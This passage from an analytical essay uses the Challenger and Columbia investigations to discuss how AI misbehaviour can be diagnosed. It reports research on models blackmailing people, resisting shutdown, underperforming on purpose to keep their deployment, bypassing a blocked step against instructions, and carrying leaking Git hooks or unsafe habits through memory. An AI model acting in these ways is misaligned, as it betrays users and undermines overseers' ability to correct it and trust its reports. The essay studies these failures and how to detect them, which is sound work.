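The reasoning that many models write before they answer may not reveal their motives. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this in scenarios where a model sometimes blackmails a person. Inserting sentences about self-preservation into the model's reasoning had almost no effect on how often it blackmailed, but sentences identifying its leverage over the person had more effect. The model's stated concern for survival therefore seems to have been a rationalization.

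Asking the model afterwards is no more reliable. Shkolnikov told his models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE." The transcript up to that point was identical in every run, so no run could contain its own secret choice. The models still named one later, with answers spread across all ten options, and when he asked why, they explained the choice they had just named. But when he wrote a secret choice into the prompt, they assigned it about 99.9% probability. *Model Incrimination* therefore uses written reasoning to generate hypotheses, then tests them by changing the model's environment.

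*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a case where this worked. Kimi K2 Thinking had a small coding task, but many old errors blocked it from saving its work. In 13% of runs it violated its instructions by getting around the block without fixing the errors, and its reasoning often remarked that fixing them would be a lot of work. As the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workarounds became steadily rarer, as one would expect if the model was avoiding effort. They then let the model choose how broad a review would be. It did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating, so they found no evidence of a cover-up, but they concede that it may have recognized the test.

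A motive can also stay hidden because it operates only in some contexts, such as when nobody seems to be watching. The UK AI Security Institute has designed a test that varies twelve features of a scenario. Six, such as monitoring or a threat to the model's continued operation, would matter to a model protecting its own interests, and the others include incidental details such as the date. An investigator can replay a call with similar variations and see which features the misleading outputs depend on.

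The opposite mistake is to find an edit that stops the behavior and conclude that the model was only confused. Sometimes confusion is the right explanation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. OpenAI's o3 is a harder case. It sometimes did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues report that two edits clarifying what the user wanted, without telling o3 to try harder, eliminated the behavior, and they conclude that confusion fully explained it.

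A researcher from an earlier study of o3 objected that some combination of edits can almost always make misbehavior disappear. He also presented data showing that o3 still underperformed under many prompts that did not mention deployment, but only when a high score had certain consequences, such as losing deployment or having knowledge removed. Singh replied that his team had not searched for an edit that worked, since they had designed the edits on a different model and applied them to o3 only once. That is a good answer to the first objection, but he also withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained the behavior. The researcher's data are harder to dismiss, because they show that the behavior depended on the consequences of a high score. Investigators should write down their edits in advance and prefer edits for which confusion and a motive predict different results.

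Finally, a replay may not restore the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored them and compared the continuations with the original runs. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations diverged, and at 20%, 20 did, because the saved states did not record the position in the random number sequence. Restoring that position fixed every case. Five copies of each state agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The test involved no language model and the final scores never differed, so we don't yet know how much such errors affect a model's conduct.

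A single writing call is easier to restore than a whole agent run because its situation consists almost entirely of text. The investigator can restore it only if the shop kept that text and the provider still offers the same version of the model. For agents, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving at least the message history and copies of the files, and warns that outside services may have changed. If the exact input is gone, the investigator can replay a reconstruction, but the result describes how the model tends to behave in similar situations and is weaker evidence about the call that misled the parent.

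## The Challenger and Columbia disasters: accepted risks and lost information

The replay test takes a call's input as given. It can't show who put each instruction or note in the input, or whether a long series of small decisions had made a danger look normal by the time the call ran. Investigators of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters faced similar questions about people.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold. A presidential commission led by William Rogers faulted the managers who overruled them, and its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* remains the main source on what happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan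 studied the same records for years and concluded that the managers had made a terrible mistake but had not committed misconduct. Judging between these accounts requires some knowledge of the rubber seals in the boosters.

### The booster joint

Each booster was a stack of steel segments that crews joined at the launch site. At each joint, called a field joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. The secondary ring was a backup.

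Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the gap, but in a 1977 test with pressurized water, the metal parts bent away from each other and opened it. The primary ring would have to follow the moving metal, and the secondary ring could lose contact altogether. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable. Thiokol did not think the problem was serious, and the design stayed.

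In December 1982 Marshall finally reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. NASA's rules required a waiver to fly such a part, and a senior official signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the secondary ring to work in all but the worst cases.

Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring. Damage became common from early 1984, after technicians raised the air pressure they used to check the joints for leaks. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition these holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. Thiokol and NASA knew this, but they kept the higher pressure because a weaker test might not detect a bad seal.

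Cold made things worse because it stiffens rubber. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then drew the plates apart, as a firing booster would. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers thought they could rely on the secondary ring only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, so a slow primary ring might leave the joint with no seal.

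### The teleconference

On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and that evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the problem by telephone. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest joint temperature of any previous flight. On that flight, in January 1985, soot had blown past the primary rings.

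Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot, and that it was blacker, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, saw no reason in the data to change the existing case for flying. At some point that night he complained that a 53-degree rule might delay the launch until April.

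Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took thirty. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend launch. When they returned to the call, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

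In the 1998 article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan points out that Thiokol had muted its line during the argument, so nobody in Alabama or Florida could tell that its engineers still objected. The engineers, in turn, did not know that people at the other two sites had been expecting the launch to stop.

The officials who controlled the launch did not hear about the dispute either. Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, to say that rough seas were driving back the ships that recovered the used boosters. He did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

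### Counting the undamaged flights

The participants in the teleconference could test Boisjoly's claim about the cold against past flights. They considered flights on which a field joint had been damaged, which had taken place at joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees. This list shows no obvious pattern, but it leaves out every flight that came back with undamaged joints, so it cannot show how often cold or warm flights suffered damage.

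The Rogers Commission compared all the flights. It found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below and on only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. One of those twenty should not count, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. The change in the leak test is also a possible confounder, since all four cold flights came after it. The Commission's flight-by-flight record makes it possible to correct for both:

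| Joint temperature at launch | Damaged field joints, all inspected flights | Damaged field joints, flights after the leak test changed |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 66°F or above | 3 of 19 | 2 of 11 |

So the difference remains among flights that had the same leak test. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of those fifteen flights would all be among the six damaged ones is about 1 in 90. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because someone who has already seen the data can choose a dividing line between cold and warm that makes the pattern look stronger. The comparison also depends on counting only field joints, which is the right count because Challenger's leak was in a field joint and the teleconference was about field joints. The nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather, and ten of the nineteen warm flights had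 damage if those joints are included.

Everyone had been reasoning from true statements, such as that soot had passed an O-ring at 75 degrees. They lacked a count of the warm flights without damage, which would have shown that the 75-degree flight was unusual. Vaughan says that the engineers had the data to chart this but never did. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, expresses less certainty that anyone had the figures in one place that night.

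### How a danger signal became an accepted risk

Vaughan thinks the teleconference makes sense only as the last in a long line of decisions. From 1981 on, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters repeatedly saw a danger signal, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. She calls the result the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept departures from a standard because earlier ones did no visible harm.

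The cold flight of January 1985 went through every step:

1. **Danger signal.** Soot had blown past the primary ring in a field joint on each booster. For the first time, heat had also reached a secondary ring.
2. **Acknowledgement.** A week later, Mulloy sent an urgent message ordering that the next flight's readiness review cover every past case of O-ring erosion.
3. **Review.** On February 8, Thiokol presented its most detailed analysis so far. It named temperature as a factor for the first time, saying that cold had made it more likely that gas would pass the ring.
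4. **Acceptance.** Thiokol warned that the next flight might behave the same way and called the condition "not desirable but acceptable." On February 21, headquarters received a one-page summary that called the risk acceptable because the exposure was brief and there was a backup ring.
5. **Launch.** The next shuttle flew on April 12, and two O-rings in its nozzle joints came back eroded.

The review was serious, and its participants could point to tests in which a ring with a deeper cut had still sealed. But once the shuttle had returned safely, the next reviewers could describe soot behind a ring as within their experience. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn is no evidence that the next is safe.

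Vaughan rejects the comparison. She argues that the engineers relied on analysis as well as luck, and that the signals were weaker at the time than they look now. Most launches showed no booster damage, the cases of damage seemed unrelated, and engineers found and fixed a local cause for each. This describes the first years fairly, but not 1985, when eight of the nine flights came back with erosion, soot or heat damage on at least one O-ring. By then an engineer could still have thought each case harmless, but could hardly have thought the cases were isolated.

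### Structural secrecy

This went on for years in an agency with many reviewers whose job was to find mistakes. Vaughan attributes their failure to structural secrecy, her term for the way an organization's structure keeps information from people who need it without anyone hiding it.

Specialization was one cause. A shuttle had about 60 million parts, and no senior official could judge the evidence on each, so reviewers outside the booster group could only question the analysis that the group gave them. They questioned it aggressively and caught errors in it, but they rarely had the means to challenge an assumption that the whole group shared. After its own investigation, the House Committee on Science and Technology similarly wrote, in a passage that Vaughan quotes, that these reviews could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that the project's managers had already judged acceptable.

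Information was also lost in summaries. Thiokol's February 1985 briefing had 18 pages, and one of its conclusions was about cold. The version for headquarters had one page and did not mention temperature. That page also relied on the backup ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on more than two years earlier. Cutting an 18-page briefing to one page for busy officials is ordinary work, and the person who does it may not intend to conceal anything.

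Moore, the official in charge of space flight, received a similar briefing in July 1985, after gas had burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint. Managers told him that a higher leak-test pressure would reduce or eliminate the erosion. They did not tell him that four nozzle joints had already flown after the higher-pressure test and all four had eroded. The Rogers Commission concluded that Moore "was not being intentionally deceived" but "was obviously misled." The same distinction applies to the heater summary in the invented safety-summary pipeline, which misled a parent although every sentence in it was true.

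NASA's safety staff should have caught what the summaries left out, but they were few, many of them worked for the people whose work they checked, and nobody invited them to the teleconference. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At headquarters, the chief engineer had twenty people for safety across the whole agency. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle and another spent a tenth. In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends to Aldrich's office, because it considered the reports no longer productive.

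These three causes call for different remedies. With a longer summary, headquarters would have learned about the cold, but reviewers would still have lacked the knowledge to dispute Thiokol's analysis. An independent safety office might have drawn the missing chart. Marshall's head of reliability later said that if his people had put the data together, the trend "just jumps off the page at you."

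### The pressure to produce

Vaughan calls her remaining factor the culture of production. NASA had won funding for the shuttle in the 1970s by promising Congress a reusable "space bus" that would fly often and largely pay for itself by carrying satellites. A long pause for tests would have broken that promise. She argues that this pressure influenced engineers mostly before anyone consciously weighed safety against the schedule. They were used to trading cost against perfection, and following the required procedures exactly reassured them that the result was safe.

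On the night of the teleconference, Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline, though nobody had ordered them to hurry. They wanted a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. They therefore divided the charts among themselves and sent them without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts that weakened the argument for delaying the launch.

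The Commission also blamed the schedule, and wrote of "unrelenting pressure" from a growing number of flights. In its account, this pressure led managers to override a warning they had understood, whereas Vaughan argues that it shaped what people regarded as a reasonable risk.

### Mistake or misconduct

Vaughan, who studied corporate wrongdoing, was looking for a case in which an organization had broken rules, and she expected to side with the Commission. In an interview for Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind." She compared the three most controversial alleged violations with NASA's written procedures and found that all three complied. Members of the Commission had taken "waiver" to mean dismissing a requirement, but at NASA a waiver was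 a formal procedure. She concluded that the disaster was a case of "mistake, not misconduct." *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), the enlarged edition of her 1996 book, describes an incremental descent into poor judgment.

Her conclusion depends partly on how she defines misconduct. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, she says that rule violations were "essential to misconduct, as I was defining it." By that definition, managers who followed the rules cannot have committed misconduct. But a manager can follow every rule and still take a risk he knows is reckless, or keep quiet about an objection because it is inconvenient.

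The Commission thought something of this sort had happened. It found that Thiokol's managers gave in to Marshall and overrode their own engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer." It was also troubled by Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems inside the center, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Commission singled out Mulloy for especially harsh criticism. The engineers' testimony supports much of this. Boisjoly said that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching, before or during the break, and that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Six months before the launch, he had written to Lund that a similar failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order."

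Documentary evidence also supports the Commission's view. In July 1985, after gas burned through the nozzle ring, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal finding that a problem must be resolved or explained before the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's problem-reporting rules required project offices to tell Aldrich's office about launch constraints, but the office apparently never heard of this one. If that rule was in force and covered the case, Vaughan's statement that no rules were broken is too strong. Whether it did is uncertain, because NASA's reporting requirements were scattered over many documents and there was little agreement about which applied.

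Four kinds of evidence would help to separate a mistake from misconduct.

The most direct evidence would be a record of what the managers privately believed. Lund had received Boisjoly's warning, and in August 1985 he wrote that a leak at any joint would be catastrophic, but he could still have thought a leak very unlikely. A note in which a manager said he expected the joint to fail would support the Commission, but neither Vaughan nor the Commission reports one.

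Vaughan says that Marshall's managers always questioned contractors hard, and that this time they had a flawed analysis in front of them. That explains why they demanded numbers, but not why, as Lund and Boisjoly both testified, they switched from demanding proof that the shuttle was safe to demanding proof that it was unsafe. Vaughan's explanation would be much stronger if older transcripts showed the same managers questioning weak arguments for launching just as hard.

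Mulloy told Aldrich about the ships but not about the O-rings. He explained that the launch rules required a discussion of weather in the recovery area but set no limit for joint temperature, and that his own level had settled the O-ring question. That is consistent with the rules, but someone who feared that Aldrich would stop the launch would have behaved the same way. An investigator could list other disputes that Mulloy's office had settled without telling Aldrich. If many of them did not threaten the schedule, the office was in the habit of not telling him about disputes it had settled.

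The last question, which the court also asked in the bank case, is what people did once they had the missing fact. Hardy and William Lucas, the director of Marshall, both testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers objected, though people often say such things after a disaster. At five on the morning of the launch, Lucas learned that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53 degrees. He had also seen Thiokol's signed statement withdrawing that advice, and he passed nothing on.

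Vaughan has the better explanation of the years from 1981 to 1985. Engineers and managers accepted the damage together, in writing, and Thiokol's engineers repeatedly recommended flying. Her account is weaker for the last night. Four managers shut their engineers out of the final decision and came back with a recommendation that did not mention the engineers' continuing objections. The managers' largest worry may well have been angering their customer, Marshall. They need not have wanted or expected a crash, but a wish to please Marshall would explain why they concealed the disagreement. It would therefore be a matching motive for the concealment, even if not for the deaths.

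### Columbia

NASA grounded the shuttle for almost three years and redesigned the joint. In her 1996 book, Vaughan warned that the conditions behind the disaster were returning. Budgets were tight again, and few of the top officials who had lived through Challenger were still in their jobs.

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The damage let in hot gas when the shuttle reentered the atmosphere on February 1. Columbia broke apart, and its crew of seven died.

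Foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could harm the shuttle, but foam came off on the first flight and on most later flights for which there were pictures. Technicians repaired the dents each time, and foam strikes came to look like a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for an explanation but flew two more missions before it was due, the second of which was Columbia's final flight.

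While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras or satellites, and requests went out by three routes. Managers shut the effort down. They asked whether there was an official requirement for the pictures, and an engineer who had sent his request through his own department instead of the mission's chain of command made little progress. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was serious, but they couldn't get them without showing that first. Lund had been in a similar position in 1986, when he felt he had to prove the boosters would fail.

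The Columbia Accident Investigation Board itself compared the accident with Challenger. It held that NASA's organization had failed both times, and that the foam, like the failed seal on Challenger, was only one cause. At a lunch after the report came out, a woman told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine.

The loss of Columbia counts against the idea that Challenger was lost because of a few bad managers, since different people were in charge in 2003. Vaughan's advance warning also supports her account. But the second accident does less to settle the question of misconduct. If a tight schedule had tempted managers in 1986 to take risks they knew were reckless, it could have tempted their successors too. The Board's agreement with Vaughan is also not fully independent evidence, because, according to Aerossurance, she first appeared before the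 Board as an expert witness and then worked for it as a researcher, developing its chapters on the organizational causes.

People studied these two cases because they ended in disaster, which also limits what we can learn from them. Many engineering projects accept small departures from their original standards, and most of those projects do not kill anyone. We can't say how dangerous this pattern is without knowing how often it ends harmlessly. The two cases do show that careful people can reach a disastrous decision through steps that each look reasonable, and that replacing the people is not enough to prevent it.

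### Signs in the records

An investigator who suspects this kind of drift can look for several traces, none of which requires a view about anyone's motives.

To find repeated waivers, the investigator lists every exception to a rule in date order, with who granted it and what evidence was new at the time. For the O-rings, the same manager imposed the launch constraint and waived it six times. Later approvals also began to cite earlier ones. The one-page summary of February 1985 cited a review from March 1984, and Aldrich later found in the records that only the 1984 review contained technical data. Approvals that all rest on one old analysis are only as reliable as that analysis, however many there are. A problem can also be marked closed without being solved. On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed because Thiokol had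 proposed closing it. The Thiokol engineer who drafted the proposal told the Commission that he wrote it "because I was asked to do it," and Marshall's managers called the entry an error.

Managers restated the standard for the rings to fit the latest result. At first, no gas was supposed to touch the rings. After damage appeared, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches gone, which left a margin of about 5%. Then, in 1985, a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches. The managers reasoned that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, that this one never had, and that a stronger leak test would prevent a recurrence. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the result should have made him doubt the calculation for the field joints too.

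Standards sometimes change for good reasons. Later tests with hot gas, for example, showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. The investigator should find out whether a new limit came from a test that could have shown it to be unsafe, or whether someone chose it after seeing a result that exceeded the old one.

To find where a caveat was lost between levels of an organization, an investigator can lay out all the documents on one issue, from the first engineer's note to the final summary, and mark where each warning last appears. In the Challenger case, the warning about cold survived two reviews in February 1985 and disappeared before the third. A summary has to leave something out, so the investigator also needs to check what else was cut. If reassuring details disappeared at about the same rate as warnings, the warnings were probably cut for length, but if the reassuring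 details mostly survived, someone or something was favoring them. In a composite system whose calls summarize earlier notes, the investigator can make the same comparison using saved copies of each version, and can also rerun the call that dropped the warning.

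## Gradual drift in AI systems with memory

When the investigator replayed the two writing calls in the invented safety-summary pipeline, they did not change its memory, the page of style advice that a separate call revises each month. A writing call that follows the current page may be innocent and still leave out a hazard that the shop would have insisted on mentioning two years earlier. This could come about in four steps:

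1. A writing call leaves out a rare hazard because it has run out of words, and no buyer complains.
2. The monthly call finds this summary among the popular ones and saves it to the style page as a good example. It does not save the reason for the omission.
3. A later writing call has plenty of room, but it reads the example and reasonably concludes that summaries can leave out hazards this rare.
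4. The next monthly call sees many summaries without such hazards and turns the habit into a rule. Any further exception is now an exception to a looser standard.

Each call acts reasonably on the record it receives, much as NASA's reviewers did when they cited earlier approvals to approve O-ring damage. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes such memory as "silently authoritative" because later calls treat a passing interaction as established knowledge.

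Real memory software often loses the reason, as in step 2. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's private habits and then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose how thoroughly to check data before merging a large product catalog. Depending on the model, such memories worsened 38% to 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. Common memory tools often stored the habit as a general instruction, without its personal context. But the agents also went wrong when the memories described that context in full, so keeping the reason is only a partial safeguard. The researchers refined their scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these rates are not estimates of drift in ordinary use.

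Summarizing can also change what a record means. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that had processed two emails granting severance of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. Its memory condensed the two awards into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant replied, "You will receive £20,000."

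### Experiments with stored memory

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence that stored text can carry bad behavior into later tasks. The researchers ran every task in a fresh session and kept only the agent's library of saved procedures between tasks, so any later change in behavior had to come from the library. One example involves Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer works on shared code. A user asks the agent to write a hook that sends private settings files to an outside address and to save it as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent installs one that leaks the files. Without the saved procedure, the agent handles the same request safely.

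The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and memory method. All of them saved unsafe procedures, and 15 carried the harm into a final session of harmless requests. The last call in such a chain may be innocent, since it installs what the library lists as standard. But the harm began with malicious requests, which the researchers had planted in nine of every 21 tasks.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents gather experience from only harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. All seven models became more likely to comply. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe compliance rose from 37% to 51%. The rate was 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, so the content of the memories caused the increase, not the longer input. The researchers think records of completed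 tasks make an agent more likely to act. Adding records of refusals reduced the unsafe behavior but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

Some of the rise reflects improved competence. On household tasks, the researchers attributed between 18% and 39% of the cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, mainly to better formatting. In those cases, memory had helped the agent complete a task it had previously failed, which is little evidence about its standards.

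Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B drew lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. With those lessons in its input, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

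They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent with ten queries every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, then began to associate refunds with high ratings. This resembles the route described above, since the system recorded one exception as a success and later calls followed it. Ten queries are too few to show how common such collapses are.

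The refund case also makes it harder to say whether individual calls are innocent. A stored example can change what a later call believes is allowed, and a call that acts on that belief may have no matching motive. But a stored lesson that refunds earn high ratings gives the call a reason to grant refunds even when customers don't deserve them. In a medical scenario from the same study, an agent with a record of successful reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. A call that misleads someone to earn a high rating has a matching motive, so the replay test must also remove any stored lines about what earns approval.

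None of these results shows a standard shifting in many small steps, as NASA's O-ring standard did. In the online tests by Zhao and colleagues, unsafe behavior rose sharply at the start and then stayed high. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer by simulating three rounds with a biased user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. On tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's failure rate rose from 73.5% to 94.0% with this feedback, and from 75.9% to 84.3% without it. The first-round rates were probably high because the researchers had put misleading entries in the memory from the beginning. Experiments therefore support each link in the chain, but slow drift built entirely from innocent exceptions is still an inference.

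### Drift within one long run

An agent can also drift during a single task without saving anything. Researchers call an agent's movement away from its assigned objective goal drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied it in four models from 2024 that managed a simulated stock portfolio. In one setting, the models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to their main goal of reducing emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the worse most of them did at switching back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the exception, had serious trouble only in the hardest version, where it failed to sell the old stocks.

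The researchers then emptied the agent's context (the text in the model's current input) at the switch, but kept the portfolio and instructions the same. The trend disappeared. Filling the context with one repeated word fragment caused much less drift than a real trading history of the same length. The researchers concluded that the agents were mostly copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, though they considered part of this evidence only suggestive.

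By 2026 this result was partly out of date. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models under pressure to abandon a profit goal in the same simulation, and those models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. A model that behaves well when continuing its own record can therefore go wrong when continuing a weaker model's record, which is a realistic danger in a composite system that uses cheap models for some calls.

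A model may clearly refuse a request and still act on it later in the same run. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that several models first refused a malicious request in writing, then later began inspecting files or making changes anyway. The paper attributes this to the refusal being only text, which did not stop the scaffold from prompting for the next step.

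The investigator can distinguish this kind of drift from drift in stored text by starting a new session with an empty context and the same memory. If the behavior disappears, the long run was responsible. If it returns, the memory is the more likely cause.

### People who stop checking

Sometimes the people working with a system change their behavior while the model and its memory stay the same. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies Vaughan's account to AI developers. That account could also apply to someone who reviews a pipeline's outputs. Suppose an employee of the shop reads every summary in the first month, finds nothing seriously wrong, and by the second year is reading one in fifty.

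Replaying model calls would not reveal the reviewer's inattention. The shop's records might show shorter review times or fewer rejected summaries, but rejections also fall when the summaries improve. A better test is to slip summaries with known faults into the queue every few months and count how many the reviewer catches. If the shop saves approved summaries as examples for later calls, the faulty ones the reviewer misses will also end up in the memory.

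### A threshold loosened twenty times

Suppose the original style page required summaries to mention any hazard with at least 10 reports per 10,000 buyers. At each of 20 monthly reviews, the call that revises the page raises this materiality threshold by 5%, because popular summaries tend to leave out rare hazards. After the last review, the threshold is 10 × 1.05²⁰, or about 26.5 reports per 10,000 buyers.

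The shop also sells a kettle whose handle has come loose for 20 of every 10,000 buyers. Under the original page, every summary of this kettle had to mention the handle. The threshold reaches 19.8 at the fourteenth review and 20.8 at the fifteenth, and from then on a writing call can leave out the handle and comply with the page. (The threshold does not explain the missing warning about the heater, which was most likely due to the word limit.)

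A manager who asks for an alert whenever the threshold changes by more than 10% in a month will never get one. If the alert measures the change from the original page instead, it comes at the second review, when the total reaches 10.25%. The manager can also learn from the direction of the changes. If each review were equally likely to raise or lower the threshold by about 5%, after 20 reviews it would usually be within about 25% of where it began. Twenty increases in a row mean that something is consistently pushing the threshold up, in this case the monthly comparison with popular summaries.

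### The earlier-memory test

The investigator tests for drift in memory by rerunning today's case with the memory from an earlier date. For the kettle, the investigator gives the writing call today's notes with the original style page, then with the current one, and compares 200 drafts from each version.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used this design on office assistants. They built up each agent's memory from a stream of messages, saved a copy after every 200, and tested each copy with the same 40 requests without letting the test add to the memory. They also ran each request with no memory. They needed fixed requests because an agent's work can change over time. In an Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the company's collapse, violations such as leaks of private information accumulated even for an agent without memory, as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

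Most kinds of memory led to more violations as they grew, even when the requests stayed the same. On invented message streams, several reached violation rates of 30% to 50%, while a memory that favored recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers caution that these rates depend on the requests they chose. Shuffling the messages left most of the upward trend in place. A chain of precedents would depend on the messages' order, so the main cause was probably the amount of stored material.

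The investigator should also compare the outputs the system now accepts with the original written standard. Someone who has not seen the later style pages applies the original page to a sample of this month's summaries, and to a sample from the first month in case the pipeline never met its own standard. This can expose drift in the reviewers, which swapping the memory would miss. The original page has to come from a dated backup. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week live deployment in which agents could edit their own operating instructions, so a current file of that kind may differ from what the owner wrote.

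The rerun can be misleading if the shop has also updated the model. Suppose it has, and the investigator can still run both versions. The table shows how many of 200 drafts mention the loose handle.

| | Original style page | Today's style page |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 190 | 22 |
| Today's model | 131 | 18 |

The style page accounts for only part of the fall from 190 at launch to 18 today. Today's model follows even the original page less reliably, so restoring that page would bring the number back only to 131. Someone who compares only the pipeline at launch with the pipeline today could blame the page for the whole fall. An investigator could also wrongly clear a page that had misled buyers for months under the old model, if the new model mentioned the handle whatever the page contained. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, the investigator can fill in only the bottom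 row, which shows what the page does now but not what caused the omissions before the update.

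## Deliberate division of knowledge to keep participants ignorant

In the hypothetical safety-summary pipeline, the reviewing call may receive only the cited notes because a programmer wanted to save money or because a manager wanted a reviewer that never objects. Replaying the call can't show which explanation is right, because the call isn't trying to hide the warning in either case. If the programmer was only saving money, the pipeline lost the warning through what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, but if the manager wanted to keep the reviewer ignorant, then the manager had a motive that matches what the pipeline did.

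Companies can benefit from keeping their employees ignorant. Diamantis notes that guilt often depends on what a defendant knew, so the audits that help a company prevent crime can also give it the knowledge that makes otherwise lawful conduct criminal. A company can avoid this by spreading information so thinly across its employees that nobody "knows" it. Even a company with this incentive, though, may be ignorant only because its offices communicate badly.

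### The copied deep fryer

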